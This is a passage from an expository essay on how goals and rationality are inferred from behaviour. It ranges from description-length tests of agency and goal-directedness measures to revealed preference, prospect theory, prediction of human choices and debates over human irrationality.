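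The post also proposes a measure of how powerful a mind is. The measure is −log₂ of the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good, by that mind's preferences, as the one it achieved. The walker who reaches the one place in 1,024 that she wanted scores 10 bits.

In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, a reader called Toby objected that this measure rates easy tasks too highly. Suppose the task is to print ten million identical bits. Only two outcomes succeed, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, although a few lines of code can do it. Printing ten million bits that play as a pleasant song is much harder but scores less, because far more outcomes count as success. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only to someone who immediately sees the short program, and would be harder for a mind that could only try solutions at random. He also conceded that for a single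 problem, stating the goal may be hardly any shorter than stating the output.

Another commenter pointed out that the score alone is weak evidence of a mind. Suppose we know that any mind at work here would score at least 100 bits. An outcome that scores 10 bits would then be evidence *against* a mind, even though chance produces one that good only once in 1,024 tries. To judge whether there is a mind, we have to compare how probable the outcome is with a mind and without one.

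### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, make this comparison explicit. They describe a system either as a *device*, which responds to its inputs in a fixed or random way, or as an *agent*, which acts to achieve a goal. With equal odds at the start, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

M_agent is the average probability that the agents under consideration would behave in this way, with each agent weighted by how plausible it was beforehand. M_device is the same average for devices. Since the length of a description is −log₂ of a probability, if the agent description is 10 bits shorter than the device description, the odds are about a thousand to one in favour of an agent.

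Three of their informal examples give different results. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, so Newton's laws do better. For a thermostat, "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a network that picks moves without looking ahead. Even so, saying that the network wants to win is far shorter than listing the numbers inside it.

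For their experiments, Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An agent wants to reach one of the balloons, and usually takes the best step towards it but sometimes doesn't. They average over all possible error rates. If there is one best direction at each step, the probability of T moves with k exceptions is

P(moves | goal) = 1/(T + 1) × 1/C(T, k) × (1/3)^k

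where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the T moves are exceptions. In bits, this charges for the number of exceptions, for when they happened and for which wrong direction the agent took each time. The walker's five exceptions would cost about 41 bits by this formula, compared with 37 when we assumed that we already knew her error rate.

A device responds only to its last move and to what is in front of it. Four moves and six kinds of cell give 24 combinations, so there are 4²⁴ fixed tables of responses, and specifying one would take 48 bits. The actual calculation averages over all the ways a device might respond to each combination, so a device that meets only a few combinations can take far fewer bits to describe. The table gives the results, converted from natural logarithms to bits.

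| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Shorter description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 | device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 26 | 16 | agent |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 121 | 104 | agent |
| Headed for one balloon, then went to another | 93 | 44 | agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 | device |

Behaviour can be far from rational and still be easier to describe with a goal. The triangle that took 66 steps instead of 36 still counts as an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach and a device would be unlikely to get there. In another trial, the triangle turned whenever it met a wall. The device description of this behaviour was more than 20 bits shorter than the agent description, even though one could say that the triangle wanted to avoid walls.

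Whether the triangle that changed direction counts as an agent depends on what kinds of agent the observer considers. Describing it as an agent takes 44 bits if the agent can change its goal on the way, but 133 bits if the agent has one fixed goal. If the observer had considered only agents with one fixed goal, the triangle would have counted as a device.

The random walk shows a weakness in the method. A plain list of 100 moves in four directions uses no model and takes 200 bits, which is shorter than either description. Yet the formula gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device, because it allows only two explanations and their probabilities must add up to 100%.

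The comparison also favoured agents, because it added no bits for their complete map or their ability to plan a route, whereas the walker's shortest-route rule added 50 bits. The triangle that went straight to its balloon was only 10 bits shorter to describe as an agent than as a device. If Orseau and colleagues had added even 11 bits to the agent descriptions for planning, and nothing to the device descriptions, the triangle would have been classified as a device.

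They discuss a more general version in which devices can be any computer program, and a program of ℓ bits has a weight of 2^−ℓ. Such a program can contain a planner and a goal, so describing an agent as a device never takes more than a fixed number of extra bits, the length of the planner. They suggest penalising programs that take a long time to run, which makes it harder to describe an agent as a device. But if agents aren't penalised for their own planning time, almost everything may look like an agent, so they also suggest a heavier penalty on complicated goals.

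### Degrees of goal-directedness

Instead of asking whether something is an agent, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much a goal helps to predict what it does. They take a possible goal and consider agents that pursue it at every level of competence, from perfect to hopeless. At each level they assume that the agent is otherwise as random as possible, which in simple cases gives the noisy rationality that Baker and colleagues used. They find the level that best predicts the behaviour and measure how much better it does than guessing:

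goal-directedness = average of Σ [log P(action | goal, best level) − log(1 / number of actions)]

In their example, a mouse can go left or right and there is cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, it scores 0.19 in natural logarithms, or about 0.28 bits. If it always goes towards the cheese, it scores 0.69, or 1 bit, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always goes away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese predicts its behaviour equally well. A system always scores zero for a goal that it can't affect.

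This score measures how much the goal shortens the second part of a two-part code. It leaves out the first part, which is the length of the goal's own description. An observer could therefore invent a goal that fits any behaviour, such as "do exactly what it did", and any system that never acts at random would get the highest possible score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by considering only goals about something other than the actions themselves, such as where the mouse ends up. They mention penalising complicated goals as an alternative, which would restore the first part of the code.

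The researchers tested the measure in a small grid where an agent tries to reach a corner without falling off a cliff, while the wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. As the agent acted more randomly, its score fell towards zero. They then made the task easier by enlarging the target from one square to four. The score for the goal they had given the agent fell, since succeeding at an easy task is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to. But the score stayed high when they searched for whichever goal fitted best. The agent always went to the nearest part of the target, so the narrower goal of reaching those squares predicted its moves better than the goal they had given it.

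MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the measure. An observer has to be able to try out different behaviour in the same surroundings, so a record of what happened isn't enough. A low score may only mean that the observer considered the wrong goals. And two systems that behave almost identically can get very different scores if one early difference takes them to different places.

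As an alternative, *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) generates sets of policies that range from completely random to strongly goal-directed and looks for features that distinguish them. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Everitt and colleagues (2025) developed a measure that accounts for a system's abilities, and found that goal-directedness in language models is distinct from how well they perform. A score based only on success can't distinguish a system that is unable to do a task from one that isn't really trying.

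Others doubt that there is anything objective to measure. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises the definition MacDermott and colleagues use and concludes that such scores show only how well a formal model fits a system. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) holds that there are generally many ways to interpret the same behaviour as an agent's, and questions whether behaviour can separate agents from non-agents even in principle. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists precise definitions of "goal" and "belief" among the things mathematicians still need to supply.

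These scores measure fit, as the doubters say, but fit isn't arbitrary. An observer who wants the triangle running in circles to look like an agent can't change its score without choosing different models or a different code.

### Whose language, and whose knowledge?

The walker's shortest-route rule was 50 bits long only because of the language we assumed. It might be 5 bits long in a language with a single word for "takes the shortest route", and 150 in one with no words for distance. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more generally that whether a system has a goal depends on a reference point that the observer chooses arbitrarily. Hibbard (2008) similarly showed that a formal measure of intelligence that weights environments by their complexity is biased unless one restricts the computer language that defines complexity.

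A language can't make everything short. Dennett considers someone who gives each of his pictures a name and sends only the name, such as the letter F. This system needs a name for every possible picture of 900 dots, and most of those names would have to be about 900 bits long. Similarly, in any language that we choose before the walk, fewer than one in 500 of all possible logs can be shortened by 10 bits or more. A saving of 103 bits, like the walker's, is therefore very unlikely to be luck. The observer only has to choose her language before she looks at the data, since afterwards she could invent a word for whatever happened.

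The choice of language also matters less when the savings are large. With 100 junctions, the walker's goal gives a shorter description than the log as long as the shortest-route rule takes less than about 153 bits to state. The choice matters much more for the weaker fountain rule, which saves about 12 bits but takes 15 to state. In a language where it took only 10, including it would shorten the description. After 1,000 junctions the rule saves 124 bits, so it belongs in the model under most reasonable languages.

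An observer's prior knowledge, like her language, affects which description is shorter. We assumed that she had a map of the town. Without one, she would have to include the map in her description for "shortest route" to mean anything, and for a single walk the plain log would probably be shorter. Dennett points out that expert chess players can take in a position from a real game at a glance but do much worse with randomly placed pieces. Beginners find both equally hard to remember.

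Dennett answers that the pattern exists whether or not a particular observer can see it. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) tries to make the pattern depend less on the observer by measuring the length of the program needed to interpret a physical system as having it. That length still depends on the language in which the program is written.

More data usually reduces the influence of both language and prior knowledge, because a better model keeps saving bits while the length of its own description stays the same. More data doesn't help when two models predict every choice equally well, as planner-reward pairs do when both fit a policy exactly. The difference between their description lengths then stays the same however many junctions the walker passes, and a different language can change which one is shorter.

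## How much better do models of human error predict?

A model that allows for human error usually makes different predictions from one that doesn't, though in extreme cases the two fit every choice equally well. With enough recorded choices, we can measure how much better the model with errors predicts. The improvement depends on how strong the rational model's assumptions are. In its weakest form, the only assumptions are that a person has some stable preferences and always picks the option she likes best among those she can afford. If her choices don't fit even that form, an observer has to add errors of some kind to the model, and some kinds improve the predictions far more than others.

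### Do people choose consistently?

One of Becker's random shoppers contradicted herself. With £100 to spend, she chose 2 bottles of wine and 16 pieces of cheese over 6 of each, which would have cost £90. After the price rise, with £150 to spend, she chose 6 of each over 2 bottles and 16 pieces, which would have cost £120.

Economists test for such contradictions with the *Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference*. Suppose a person's choices show, directly or through a chain of comparisons, that she likes A at least as much as B. She violates the axiom if she ever chooses B when A would have cost less. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if a finite set of choices satisfies the axiom, they all maximise a single utility function (a reward function over bundles of goods).

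The axiom gives only a pass or a fail. Afriat also devised an efficiency index, which measures how serious the contradictions are by pretending that every budget was smaller by the same proportion. At a fraction e of the budget, choosing A over B counts as a preference only if

e × (what she spent on A) ≥ what B would have cost

The shopper's preference for 2 and 16 still counts as long as e × £100 is at least £90, and her preference for 6 of each still counts as long as e × £150 is at least £120. Once e falls below 0.9, the first preference no longer counts and the contradiction disappears, so her score is 0.9. Someone who never contradicts herself scores 1.

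Two budgets are a weak test of consistency, so a score of 0.9 is less respectable than it sounds. In this example, a shopper who spends a random share of her money on wine contradicts herself only if she buys fewer than 5 bottles on the £100 budget and more than 5 on the £150 budget. The first happens half the time and the second a third of the time, so five in six random shoppers would pass, and the average score across all random shoppers would be about 0.98. Each extra budget gives a random shopper another chance to contradict herself, which can lower her score but never raise it.

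Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, therefore gave 25 budgets to each of 1,182 Dutch adults, recruited from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population. Each budget was a line on a computer screen. For example, a participant might be able to choose either 80 points in one account or 60 in the other, or any mixture on the line between. At the end, the computer picked one round and one of the two accounts at random, with equal chances, and paid the participant €0.25 for every point in that account. Twenty-five budgets make 300 pairs, which the researchers considered enough for a powerful test, one that a random chooser would very likely fail.

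The average score was 0.881, so the budgets had to shrink by about 12% to remove a typical participant's contradictions. In an earlier laboratory experiment, students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954, even though they faced 50 budgets. Among the Dutch participants, people with low incomes scored 3.3 percentage points below people with high incomes, and older people scored 5.1 points below younger ones.

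Someone can get a perfect score and still choose badly. A participant who put every point in the same account each time would score 1, even though that account would often give her fewer points for the same chance of being paid. To detect this, Choi and colleagues combined each person's choices with their mirror image, in which the two accounts swap places. Since the accounts were equally likely to pay out, a sensible person's combined choices should still be consistent. When the choices were combined this way, the average score fell to 0.733.

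Among 517 households, those in which the person who managed the finances scored one standard deviation higher in the experiment also had about 18% more wealth, after adjusting for income, education and occupation. Other versions of the analysis gave estimates between 15% and 19%, and adjusting for the household's earlier income hardly changed the result. This suggests that the index measures a real skill, though people with more money to manage may also get more practice.

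Most people, then, are neither fully consistent nor close to random. But the index allows any preferences, so it can't predict what someone will choose next. To predict that, an observer has to specify what the preferences are like.

### Two theories of risky choice

Much of the evidence on this comes from gambles, where the experimenter knows the prizes and the odds. Suppose a gamble pays a high prize with probability p and a low prize otherwise. According to *expected utility* theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, a person values it at

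p × u(high) + (1 − p) × u(low)

where u gives the value of an amount of money to her. A common choice is u(x) = x^α. If α is below 1, each extra pound is worth less to her than the one before, which makes her cautious. If α is 1, she cares only about the average payout, or *expected value*.

*Prospect theory*, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed, replaces the probability p with a distorted weight w(p):

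w(p) × u(high) + (1 − w(p)) × u(low), where w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

If γ and δ are both 1, then w(p) = p and the model reduces to expected utility. A γ below 1 makes small probabilities count for more than they should and large ones for less. δ sets how optimistic or pessimistic the person is overall. The full theory also has separate rules for losses.

Suppose a ticket gives a 5% chance of £100 and otherwise nothing. An expected-utility maximiser with an α of 0.8 would value it at £2.36. Economists call this the ticket's *certainty equivalent*, the sure amount that someone values as much as the gamble. Someone who follows prospect theory, with the same α, a γ of 0.5 and a δ of 1, gives the 5% chance a weight of about 19%, so their certainty equivalent is about £12.26. If a friend offers £8 for the ticket, the expected-utility maximiser sells it and the person who follows prospect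 theory keeps it.

Expected utility could match the £12.26 if we raised α to about 1.43, but some choices are inconsistent with it whatever the shape of u. Suppose someone can have £30 for certain or an 80% chance of £40. She is then offered a 25% chance of £30 or a 20% chance of £40. The second offer divides both probabilities by four, so an expected-utility maximiser who took the certain £30 must also prefer the 25% chance of £30. With the parameters above, prospect theory predicts that she will take the certain £30 but then choose the 20% chance of £40. It weights the 80% chance at only 67%, which makes the certain £30 more attractive. It weights 25% and 20% at 37% and 33%, which are close enough that she prefers the chance of the larger prize. This is a version of the Allais paradox, one of the best-known failures of expected utility.

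### How flexible is prospect theory?

Prospect theory can explain the switch partly because it has more parameters, and a model with enough parameters can fit any data. The two-part code corrects for this by penalising longer models. Drew Fudenberg and his co-authors instead measure how well a model fits real data and how well it fits hypothetical data.

*Completeness* measures the fit to real data. No rule based only on prizes and probabilities can predict everyone's certainty equivalents, because, as *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) points out, different people value the same gamble differently. The best such a rule can do is predict the average for each gamble. Completeness is the share of the achievable improvement over a simple baseline that a model delivers:

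completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error)

Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, applied this to people's valuations of 25 gambles. Their baseline, which valued each gamble at its expected value, had an average squared error of 98.3. Prospect theory reduced this to 63.8, and the lowest achievable error was about 61.9, so prospect theory is about 95% complete. But the error itself fell by only 35%, because most of what remains comes from differences between people's valuations, which neither theory is used here to predict.

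*Restrictiveness* measures how badly a model fits invented data. The researchers generate valuations at random, subject to a few sensible rules. For example, a gamble must be worth something between its two prizes, and improving a prize or its odds must not make the gamble worth less. They then fit the model to each invented data set:

restrictiveness = average model error on invented data / average baseline error on invented data

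A model that could fit anything scores 0, and one that fits the invented data no better than the baseline scores 1. The score depends on how far a model is from the data sets it can't fit exactly, as well as on how many of them there are. If all possible data sets were laid out as a fine chequerboard, a model that allowed only the black squares would fit half of them exactly, but it would score about 0.02 because it would never be far from any of them. A model that requires only that one outcome be larger than another also fits half exactly, but it scores about 0.30.

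In the version that Fudenberg, Gao and Liang published in 2026, prospect theory has a restrictiveness of 0.28. With only three parameters, it can get fairly close to most patterns of valuation that obey the basic rules. Its 95% completeness is therefore less impressive than it looks, though it still fits real people's valuations much better than invented ones. The theory rules out more when gambles have more outcomes, with restrictiveness rising to 0.57 for three outcomes and 0.83 for six.

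Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026), in *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, repeated the comparison using 179 people's valuations of the 25 gambles. They generated artificial data differently, covering a continuous range of gambles, and used TabPFN, a flexible machine-learning model, as their standard of 100% completeness.

| Model | Free parameters | Completeness | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | α | 0.25 | 0.85 |
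| Expected utility with optimism or pessimism | α, δ | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Distorted probabilities only | γ | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Prospect theory without δ | α, γ | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| Prospect theory without α | γ, δ | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Full prospect theory | α, γ, δ | 0.98 | 0.12 |

Adding γ to expected utility raises completeness from 25% to 98%, so most of the predictable variation that expected utility misses comes from the way people treat small and large probabilities. Adding δ as well doesn't improve completeness, but it cuts restrictiveness from 0.58 to 0.12, because the theory can then fit many patterns of behaviour that people don't seem to show, at least in this experiment. Two models with two parameters each can also differ greatly in flexibility, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to it.

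The table's comparison is a little unfair to expected utility, because it includes only utility curves of the form x^α with α no greater than 1. Another curve might predict better, although no curve could explain the Allais switch.

Completeness also measures how well each theory predicts with its best-fitting parameters. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) proposes a measure that accounts for how likely each parameter setting is under the theory. A theory scores lower on this measure if many of those settings fit badly, even if one fits very well.

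In games, a model much closer to rationality does well. Fudenberg and colleagues used 466 games in which each player has three options and no previous experience of the game. One model assumes that a player expects her opponent to choose at random and responds with noisy rationality, usually picking the option with the best average payoff. Its one parameter measures how reliably she does so. The model is 72.7% complete, with a restrictiveness of 0.97.

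Another model adds a second parameter for how far players reason about each other's reasoning, and is 72.9% complete. Removing random error from this model lowers its completeness to 43.6%. Allowing for random error therefore improves these predictions much more than allowing for different depths of reasoning.

### Predicting new choices

A stronger test is to predict choices in problems that the modeller hasn't seen. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, describe a public competition to do this. Teams received data on 210 problems, each a choice between two gambles, and had to predict how many people would choose each gamble in 60 new problems. The problems included the Allais paradox and 13 other well-known anomalies. In some, participants didn't know all the odds, and they chose repeatedly and saw the results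 of earlier choices.

The organisers supplied a model called BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools) as a starting point. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) explains that in BEAST people respond to expected values but also imagine a sample of possible outcomes, partly in a biased way. Someone who imagines only a few draws from a gamble with a 5% chance of a prize will often imagine no wins, and may turn the gamble down even when it is worth taking.

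After the competition, Plonsky and colleagues compared several models on 48 new problems in which people knew the odds and got no feedback. The table shows each model's average squared error, the square root of that error in percentage points, and the "equivalent number of observations". This last number is roughly how many people we would have to watch before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model does.

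| Model | Squared error | Typical error | Equivalent observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory without random error | 0.1406 | 37.5 points | 1.0 |
| Prospect theory with random error | 0.0198 | 14.1 points | 7.2 |
| BEAST | 0.0100 | 10.0 points | 15.2 |
| BEAST combined with machine learning | 0.0092 | 9.6 points | 16.8 |

Random error makes the biggest difference here too. Without it, prospect theory predicts that everyone will choose the same option, which is badly wrong whenever people are divided. Adding random error to the theory reduces its squared prediction error by 86%. Replacing prospect theory with BEAST halves the remaining error, and machine learning removes another 8%.

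The comparison doesn't include expected utility, so it doesn't show how well a noisy rational model would have predicted. But sensitivity to expected value is one of the two main mechanisms in BEAST, the most accurate theory in the table. Plonsky and colleagues were surprised that the most useful theories looked so unlike mainstream ones, which start from rational choice and add deviations to it. One reason for caution is that Ido Erev, who helped develop BEAST, also helped organise the competition. BEAST had also been fitted to more data than its rivals, including choices with feedback, although the researchers had expected it to be at a disadvantage on problems without feedback.

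The winning entry combined BEAST with machine learning and had an equivalent number of observations of 23.7. A purely behavioural model based on BEAST came second with 22.7, which was not significantly worse. The only entry that used no behavioural theory came sixteenth out of 20, with 15.2.

These teams had data on only 210 problems, and machine learning may need far more. In a 2021 study, Joshua Peterson and colleagues used about 10,000 choice problems. They wrote that large data sets and machine learning offer "enormous potential for uncovering new cognitive and behavioral phenomena" (quoted in Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022, *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*). Theory may matter less when a flexible model has that many examples.

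In a newer account of their research, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues report that BEAST combined with machine learning outperforms deep neural networks on large data sets too, and predicts accurately across different experimental settings. The published version, *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025), concludes that building on a behavioural theory can help even when data are plentiful and the theory predicts poorly by itself.

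*Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision making* (2025) analysed more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 two-player games. A deep neural network predicted people's choices better than the leading theories did, so the theories were missing some systematic pattern in those choices.

Andrews and colleagues fitted expected utility, prospect theory and two machine-learning methods to some groups' valuations of gambles, then used them to predict other groups' valuations. When the training and test data came from the same group, machine learning was slightly better in most cases. Across groups, the economic models were more reliable. The researchers divided each model's error by the lowest error that any of the methods could achieve when fitted directly to the new group, so a ratio of 1 is about as good as possible. The middle 90% of ratios ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory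 and from 1.02 to 6.42 for a *random forest*, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

The random forest did worse when the gambles were new. The reason was not that it had learned the quirks of particular people, since every method transferred about equally well when the groups had all valued the same gambles. Prospect theory has a formula that applies to any prizes and odds, so it can be used to predict how people will value gambles that weren't in the original data.

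### Predictors that nobody can follow

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) try to predict human choices without a separate theory for each task. They took Llama 3.1 70B, a language model released by Meta, and trained it further on Psych-101, a collection of psychology experiments written out as text. Psych-101 contains more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. They report that the resulting model, also called Centaur, predicts the choices of people it wasn't trained on better than existing cognitive models do, and that it works in some kinds of task that weren't in its training data. Smaller models, and models without the extra training, were less consistent on those tasks.

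Centaur's creators consider it a candidate for a unified theory of cognition, partly because its internal workings seem to become more like human ones as it is trained. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur predicts remarkably well but raises several objections to this interpretation. A central question is whether reproducing people's behaviour is evidence that a model works as people do. Dennett's chess programs can choose the same move even when they work quite differently, which is a reason for doubt.

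Prospect theory offers an explanation of people's choices, which even a perfect copy of human choice would lack. According to the theory, the woman who turned down £8 for her ticket treats a 5% chance as if it were about 19%. An adviser could therefore show her a hundred tickets with five winners among them and see whether she changes her mind, or predict that she will also pay too much to insure against a rare accident. Centaur might predict just as accurately that she would keep the ticket, but the adviser couldn't tell from its billions of numbers what to try. He could run it on many variations of the offer and look for a pattern, but he would then be using it to build a simpler theory.

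Researchers have several ways to make machine-learning predictions of behaviour easier to understand. Those who studied 2,400 games modified their neural network to produce a behavioural model that people can interpret. Plonsky and colleagues note that the predictions of their winning entry correlated at 0.963 with those of BEAST alone. Nobody could follow how the entry combined its 38 inputs, but BEAST offers a reasonable explanation of the prediction in almost every case. BEAST explains least where the two sets of predictions differ, which is also where machine learning adds something.

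Fudenberg, Gao and You gave the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 the average valuations of the 25 gambles and asked it to write a program that predicts certainty equivalents. In one version, the model only wrote the program. In the other, it could also run code and test its ideas for up to 20 rounds. The programs from both versions were about 99% complete. In all ten trials on the real data, the model in both versions wrote a formula that combines a utility curve with distorted probabilities, as prospect theory does, although the instructions mentioned no theory.

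The model doesn't always use such formulas. When the version that could test its ideas received invented data, it chose one only 10% of the time. It could also fit almost any invented data set, with a restrictiveness of 0.025, so it could have used something quite different for the real valuations if that had worked better. However, the data are public and prospect theory is famous, so both may have been in the language model's training data.

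Flexibility didn't guarantee good predictions either. Another system, AIDE, used a language model to write and select machine-learning programs. It fitted invented data almost as easily, with a restrictiveness of 0.044, but it was only 74% complete on the real valuations. The invented data contained no noise, whereas real people disagree in their valuations, and a flexible method can fit their disagreements as if they were a pattern.

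For these simple gambles, a theory that people can understand predicts almost as well as the best machine-learning models. Prospect theory with two parameters captures about 98% of the improvement those models achieve. The simple explanation falls further short in the 466 games, where the noisy one-parameter model captures about 73% of the improvement.

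## Can apparent errors be explained as rational after all?

Prospect theory and BEAST describe the errors people make, but someone who wants to keep the rationality assumption can deny that they are errors. Suppose the caller pays £9 for the first bottle of red that seems acceptable, although an equally good one further along the shelf costs £7. He seems to have wasted £2, but an observer can still explain his choice as rational in three ways.

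She can change his goal by supposing that he wants the boss to see him buying a more expensive bottle, or change his beliefs by supposing that he thinks £9 is the lowest price in the shop. Or she can take into account the effort of thinking. He would like to save money and knows there may be a cheaper bottle, but comparing labels takes time and attention he values more than the likely saving.

All three explanations fit the purchase, but they make different predictions about other evenings.

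| Explanation of the £9 purchase | If someone points out the £7 bottle | If he has plenty of time |
|---|---|---|
| He wants to be seen buying a dearer bottle | still pays £9 | still pays £9 |
| He thinks £9 is the lowest price | pays £7 | still pays £9 |
| Comparing bottles isn't worth the effort | pays £7 | looks further and pays less |

### Changing the goal or the beliefs

In the *ultimatum game*, one player receives $10 and offers part of it to a stranger. If the stranger accepts, they split the money as proposed, and if she refuses, neither gets anything. They play only once and don't know each other's identity. A stranger who cared only about money would accept any offer. But Samuels and Stich (2015), in *Irrationality*, report that people often reject offers of less than a quarter of the total. Rejecting these offers makes sense if people also value fairness and will give up money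 to punish someone who treats them unfairly.

Some evolutionary psychologists have suggested that this preference for fairness is innate and exists in all cultures, but some evidence counts against this. Among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon, the most common offer is only 15%, and people almost always accept low offers. In another game, players contribute to a fund that benefits the whole group and can then pay to reduce someone else's winnings. In several societies, some players paid to punish people who had contributed *more* than average, which is the opposite of what we would expect from people who prefer fairness. An observer could attribute some other goal to these players, such as humbling generous contributors, but if she chooses a new goal for each society after seeing how people play, she is only redescribing what they did.

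The best-known case for changing the beliefs we attribute to people is an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They described a woman called Linda, who is outspoken, studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination as a student, and asked people to rank eight statements about her by probability. Among people with no training in statistics, 89% ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller", as did 85% of a group of graduate students who had studied statistics. This ranking can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

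Participants may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, as they might if someone mentioned both possibilities in conversation. Their ranking would then be sensible. Samuels and Stich agree that it is often unclear whether participants understand a question as the experimenter intended.

Another experiment by Kahneman and Tversky makes this explanation less convincing. *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (Stich, 1985) describes how one group read personality profiles and judged how likely each person was to be, say, a lawyer. A second group judged how likely the same people were to be Republican lawyers. When a profile sounded like a Republican but not like a lawyer, the second group gave a higher probability than the first. The first group hadn't seen the phrase "Republican lawyer", so they had little reason to think that "lawyer" meant a lawyer who wasn't a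 Republican.

An error is even harder to explain by attributing different beliefs to the person when the experimenter controls the evidence. Lee Ross and his colleagues asked people to distinguish real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them made-up scores. The researchers then admitted this and showed each participant the instruction sheet that had fixed the score in advance. Participants given high scores still rated their own ability much higher than those given average scores did. To call them rational, an observer would have to suppose that they didn't believe the researchers' admission or had found some other evidence of their talent.

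### Slips and competence

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued in 1981 that experiments like these could never show that people are irrational. He pointed out that the students who do badly in them come from the same group that goes on to run the institutions of modern civilisation (*Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?*, reprinted as Cohen, 2008).

Defenders of human rationality often borrow a distinction from linguistics. Fluent speakers have *competence*, meaning that they know the grammar of their language, but their *performance* suffers when they are tired or distracted. Similarly, people may know the right principles of reasoning and still make mistakes when they apply them.

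Cohen argued that people's competence in reasoning can't fall short of the standard for good reasoning, because theories of both rest on the same evidence. A psychologist who calls an inference a mistake needs a theory of correct inference, and Cohen held that such a theory must rest on people's considered intuitions about which inferences are sound. A theory of people's competence rests on those same intuitions. In his view, when a participant's answer is marked wrong, either the participant slipped, misunderstood the question or never learned the relevant mathematics, or the experimenter used the wrong standard.

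Stich and the psychologist Richard Nisbett had already raised a difficulty for this kind of argument in 1980. Some people think carefully and still accept the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a coin is more likely to land tails after a run of heads. If considered intuitions set the standard for good reasoning, the fallacy would be good reasoning for those people.

The opposing view is that people lack the right rules for many problems and use simple shortcuts, or *heuristics*, instead. *Rethinking Rationality* (Samuels, Stich and Tremoulet, 2012) explains that some psychologists mean this when they say the experiments have "bleak implications" for human rationality. There is little doubt that most of the results can be replicated, and the disagreement is over how to interpret them.

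One of the most studied problems is the *selection task*. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show E, a consonant, 5 and 4. Participants must say which cards they need to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an odd number on the other. The answer is E and 4, because only a vowel paired with an even number would break the rule. Many people choose E and 5. In a version with shapes instead of letters, five of 128 university students answered correctly.

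If these were random slips, people wouldn't keep making the same few mistakes. Stich also reports that when experimenters uncovered a rule-breaking card, many participants agreed that it broke the rule but still insisted they hadn't needed to see it. He uses this against Dennett, who ties belief so closely to rationality that people who reason badly enough would have no beliefs. These participants clearly have beliefs about the cards, and they defend them. Stich thinks we can recognise such beliefs because we can imagine making the same mistakes, which is close to Grandy's principle of humanity.

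People do much better on some other versions of the same problems. When the rule was that a sealed envelope must have a fivepenny stamp, 22 of 24 participants chose correctly. Researchers also asked staff and students at Harvard Medical School how likely it is that someone who tests positive for a disease has it, if one person in 1,000 has the disease and the test wrongly gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. The answer is about 2%, because there are about 50 false positives for each true one. Only 18% gave an answer close to this, and 45% said 95%. In a later study that described the problem in numbers of people instead of percentages, 76% answered correctly.

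These improvements count against the claim that people can't reason about rules or probabilities. But they don't show that people have the general competence Cohen had in mind, since a person who understood the principle should be able to use it in either version. Evolutionary psychologists suggest that people reason best with the kinds of information our ancestors had, such as how often something happened.

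Natural selection doesn't guarantee accurate beliefs either. Stich describes rats that ate food with a distinctive flavour and then fell ill because experimenters exposed them to radiation. After one such illness, the rats avoided anything with that flavour. He suspects that most illnesses in wild rats don't come from food, in which case this way of learning produces mostly false beliefs. The rats' behaviour may still be sensible, because a rat loses little by avoiding a harmless food but could die from eating poison.

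### The cost of thinking

Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that the usual standard of rationality is impossible to meet. To be sure of choosing the best move in chess, for example, a player would have to consider about 10¹²⁰ possible continuations. *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, 2017) describes Simon's alternative, *bounded rationality*, which takes the mind's limits into account. An agent with limited time should often *satisfice*, which means taking the first option that is good enough.

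Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, turn this idea into a method for building models of the mind. According to *resource rationality*, people use the strategy h* that gives the best results after subtracting the cost of using it:

h* = the h in H that maximises E[u(result) | h] − E[cost | h]

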